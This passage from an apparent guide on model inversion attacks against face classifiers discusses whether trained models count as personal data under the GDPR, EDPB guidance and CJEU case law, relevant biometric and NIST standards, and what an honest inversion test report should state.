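Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, said they knew of no documented inversion attacks "in the wild" and that it remained unclear how well such attacks worked in practice. Their statement predates the generator-based attacks on deep face classifiers, so it is poor evidence about the present. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, cited research papers in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) to show that attackers can extract personal data from models. These included the 2015 attack by Fredrikson and colleagues and *The Secret Revealer*. Adler's early tests used commercial face recognition software, but they were also experiments, so they show that products were vulnerable without showing that criminals exploited them.

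A lack of documented incidents would be weak evidence that nobody carries out these attacks. Someone who inverts a copied model leaves no trace on the model owner's systems, and the person whose face they recover has no way of finding out. If each attack had a 2% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance that none of 50 attacks did.

The absence of known cases may also mean that inversion is rare, because attackers can often find a photograph on social media or steal a database of templates with less effort. But it would be rare mainly for people whose faces are easy to find elsewhere. The tester should therefore judge the risk from what an attacker could do and gain, rather than assume an attack is unlikely because no cases are known.

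### When a trained model counts as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if the organisation or another person could identify them by means they are reasonably likely to use, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. A labelled photograph of an employee meets this definition, and Veale and colleagues argue that a model trained on such photographs can meet it too.

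Veale and colleagues compare an invertible model to pseudonymised data, which identify a person only when combined with additional information kept separately. In their analogy, the model is the pseudonymised training set, and another dataset about the same people is the key. If one organisation has both and can carry out the inversion, the model would be personal data in its hands. For cases where different organisations have them, they rely on *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which held that one party doesn't need to have all the identifying information for data to be personal.

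The analogy fits a staff classifier well. If its outputs are labelled with names, the file already contains the key. If employee numbers replaced the names, the staff list would become the key, but colleagues could still recognise a good reconstruction without the list.

Under this classification, a company that passed on an invertible model without a legal basis would probably be responsible for a data breach if someone inverted it. A former employee might be able to demand erasure, which could require retraining the model. Veale and colleagues see problems with their own argument. The right to object might give each person in the training set a veto over the whole model. They consider it arbitrary for people's rights to depend on a security flaw, since a model can harm people without being invertible. They add that a regulator may be unable to prove a leak without the attacker's additional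 dataset. This last problem is smaller for faces, because anyone can download a public face generator, although the regulator would still need photographs of the employees to check the results.

### The regulators' test

The EDPB says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and requires a case-by-case assessment. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant, "for any data subject", both that someone could extract a training subject's personal data from the model and that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident.

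Average attack accuracy is a poor guide to the legal question because the test applies "for any data subject". A recovery rate of 2% in a model of 400 employees still affects eight people. An organisation that claims its model is anonymous therefore needs results for individuals, especially those with few or unusual training photographs.

The EDPB says that a model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to provide personal data about people in its training set, for example by answering questions about a specific person. A staff classifier arguably fits this description, because its purpose is to return the names of people it was trained on. However, the EDPB doesn't discuss face classifiers, and the company could reply that the user must already have a photograph of the person. If the argument is right, even perfect resistance to inversion wouldn't make the staff classifier anonymous.

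For other models, the EDPB lets regulators expect different levels of testing depending on who has access. An unknown number of people may use unknown methods against a public model, while an internal one may be available only to employees. Even so, the owner has to consider direct access to the model and unintended disclosure. The bank's rate limit affects the risk from queries, but not what someone could extract from a stolen copy of the weights.

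If regulators can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, they can conclude that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. They can do so even if no one has recovered a face from the model.

### Identifiable to whom?

The CJEU addressed a related question in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments and sent 1,104 of them to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each carried a random code that only the agency could link to the comment's author. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, argued that the comments were still personal data after the transfer because the agency could identify the authors.

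The CJEU held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the agency, but might not be for Deloitte. That would require pseudonymisation that Deloitte could not undo and that also stopped it from identifying authors in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other information.

But the Court added that if an organisation gives data to people who have reasonably likely means of identifying someone, the data are personal for those recipients and, indirectly, for the organisation. The company with the reception app can't rule out that some recipients of its model's weights have a public face generator, a graphics card and an employee's name. If such a recipient could recover the employee's face, then under the Court's reasoning, sharing the weights would probably count as sharing personal data. The weights might not be personal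 data for a hosting company that stores only an encrypted copy of the model and can't obtain the key.

The case was about written comments, not models, and leaves room for disagreement. EDRi's *When data relate to us*, a commentary from a digital rights campaign group, argues that identifiability depends on what anyone could reasonably do with the information, and that pseudonymisation doesn't remove protection. The Court's limit on sharing supports part of this view, but its conclusion about recipients like Deloitte is hard to reconcile with the rest.

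In *Between Nuance and Caution*, Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) accepts that data can be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another, but warns against assuming that pseudonymisation is enough. She notes that the Court considered only the expected recipient, not outsiders who might later obtain the data. To cover them, she recommends the UK regulator's "motivated intruder" test, which starts by considering who might realistically try to identify people and how. A well-designed inversion test applies much the same approach to a face classifier.

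### Proposed changes to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* describes a draft that would add three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The change would have made the definition depend on whether the particular organisation holding the information could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed redefining personal data, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*.

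The member states have since moved away from the proposal. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text circulated in May 2026 deleted the new test. On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. It was not yet law, because the Council still had to negotiate with the Parliament. A test report that discusses whether a model is personal data should give the date of the legal assessment.

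### Standards for templates and attacks

The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 covers the protection of stored biometric data. Its main requirements for protected templates are irreversibility (nobody can recover the original biometric data from a protected template), unlinkability (nobody can tell that templates in two databases belong to the same person) and renewability (the operator can replace a stolen template with a new one).

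These requirements suit the bank better than the company with the app. The bank can cancel a stolen template and enrol the customer again. The company can retrain its classifier, but the old weights may still reveal the same face. Protecting the stored template isn't enough even for the bank, because the attack that uses accept/reject answers works without any data from storage.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks on the models themselves. It uses the term "data reconstruction" for privacy attacks that infer the content or features of training data, and separates these from membership inference and from property inference, which concerns the training data as a whole. It leaves attacks on the surrounding computer systems to ordinary cybersecurity, so a tester who used only this taxonomy could overlook the theft of the bank's template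 database.

Sources differ on what "white-box" access means. NIST uses the term for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Someone who has the weights but not the training photographs is a "gray-box" attacker in this scheme, but most inversion papers call that attacker white-box.

### What an honest test report states

The EDPB expects documentation to show who tested a model, when, how and to what extent, along with the threat model and the results. For an inversion test, the report should contain at least the following:

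- The access the tester had, including what the interface returned and how many queries each attack used, and whether a real attacker could get more.
- Everything the tester supplied from outside the model, especially the generator and its training photographs, and how closely those photographs match the private ones.
- Every attack tried, including failures, with its loss, learning rate, stopping rule and any adaptation to a defence.
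- The evaluators and their error rates, with separate results for human viewers and for images chosen before and after selection.
- The results for each control, including real photographs, reconstructions of other people and a model retrained without the target.
- The number of people tested, how the tester chose them, and which of them the attack recovered, under code numbers instead of names.

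If the developer relied on differential privacy, the tester should also report whether the guarantee covers a single photograph or all of a person's photographs. The tester should store successful reconstructions as securely as the training photographs and keep them out of any widely circulated version of the report.

A negative result needs the most careful wording because, according to the EDPB, passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. NIST also notes that developers adopt many defences that appear to work but have not been proven to. Testing only a sample can also miss vulnerable people by chance. If a tester selects 100 people at random from the 1,000 a model covers and recovers none of them, the same attacks could still work on nearly 30 of the 1,000 (at 95% confidence).

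No test can establish that a model does not leak faces. An evaluator could honestly write, "In November 2026 we tried to reconstruct the faces of 100 randomly chosen people from the model, with full access to its weights, using three attacks and two generators. Viewers recognised none of them more often than in the controls. We did not test attackers who have other photographs of the same people, and a better generator could change the result."
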